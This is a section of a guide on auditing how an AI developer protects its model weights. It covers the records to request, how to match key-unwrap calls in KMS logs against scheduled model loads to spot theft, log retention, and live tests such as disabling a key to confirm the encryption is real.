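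### An auditor's procedure

An auditor should begin with documents, but collect the logs directly from the systems that produce them, because the team under audit could leave entries out of an export. The request should cover:

1. the registry of every place where weights are stored, including backups and partners' sites
2. a list of all KEKs, with what each one covers, its creation and retirement dates, and who may wrap, unwrap or change its policy
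3. the log of the root key ceremony, and the certificate and current mode of each HSM
4. the records of the last recovery drill and of any keys destroyed
5. the KMS, HSM, storage and job scheduler logs for the same period

The most revealing check compares the unwrap calls in the KMS log with the loads that the scheduler started. If each checkpoint has 1,000 DEKs and each serving node needs 500 of them, a busy day for the example developer might look like this.

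| Source | Unwrap calls |
|---|---|
| 190 resharding jobs | 190,000 |
| One start of the 400-node fleet | 200,000 |
| Five restarts of single nodes | 2,500 |
| Expected total | 392,500 |
| KMS log | 393,500 |

The difference of 1,000 calls is exactly enough to unwrap one complete checkpoint, but an engineer might put it down to retries because it is only a quarter of a percent. The auditor therefore has to match the calls to individual jobs, machines and checkpoints, not just compare totals.

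Missing calls deserve the same attention. If the scheduler shows that a node loaded the model but the KMS log has no matching request, the node either got its keys from a cache or read plaintext weights. The storage log can also show a download of 14 TB of ciphertext with no unwrap calls afterward. This may be a routine backup, or someone may be collecting ciphertext and hoping to get the keys later.

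The auditor should also compare policy changes with the approvals on file. The KMS log should be checked against the HSM's own count of operations, since an intruder who controls the KMS could delete entries from its log. AWS records every rotation in the customer's activity log, but that record shows only that a new key version exists. To confirm that the DEKs were rewrapped, the auditor has to check in some old shards which KEK is listed with the wrapped DEKs.

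Keeping logs for a long time takes very little storage. At an assumed 1 kB per entry, logs of the 393,500 daily calls in the example take up about 0.4 GB a day, or just under 290 GB over two years, which is 2 percent of the size of one checkpoint. If the logs go back only 30 days, the developer might never learn when a theft began.

Live tests show whether the controls work outside the documents. All of these can use a test model of little value.

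| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Load the test model from an authorised account when no job is scheduled | The security team calls within minutes |
| Revoke a node's access, then restart the node | It can't load the model |
| Disable the test model's KEK and restart all its replicas | None of them can load the model |
| Have new staff restore a shard from the backups alone | The shard decrypts and its signature is valid |
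| Destroy the KEK, then try to recover the model from every backup | Nobody can recover it |

The third test is the quickest way to expose encryption that exists only on paper. If the replicas start normally without the KEK, they never needed it. Other signs are easy to find once an auditor looks for them:

- The policy promises yearly rotation, but the oldest active KEK dates from the year the company set up the system.
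- "Encrypted" in the registry turns out to mean the storage provider's default setting.
- Training, evaluation and serving all unwrap keys through one shared account.
- The KMS log exists, but nobody can name the last alarm it raised.
- The company has backup smartcards and no record that anyone has ever used them.

A yearly audit can miss a control that fails the following week. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) similarly concludes from two years of repairs that security controls last only if a company validates them continuously. The developer can automatically compare unwrap calls with scheduled loads every day. The auditor can then test that comparison by making an unscheduled load without warning the people who run the comparison, and seeing whether they notice.
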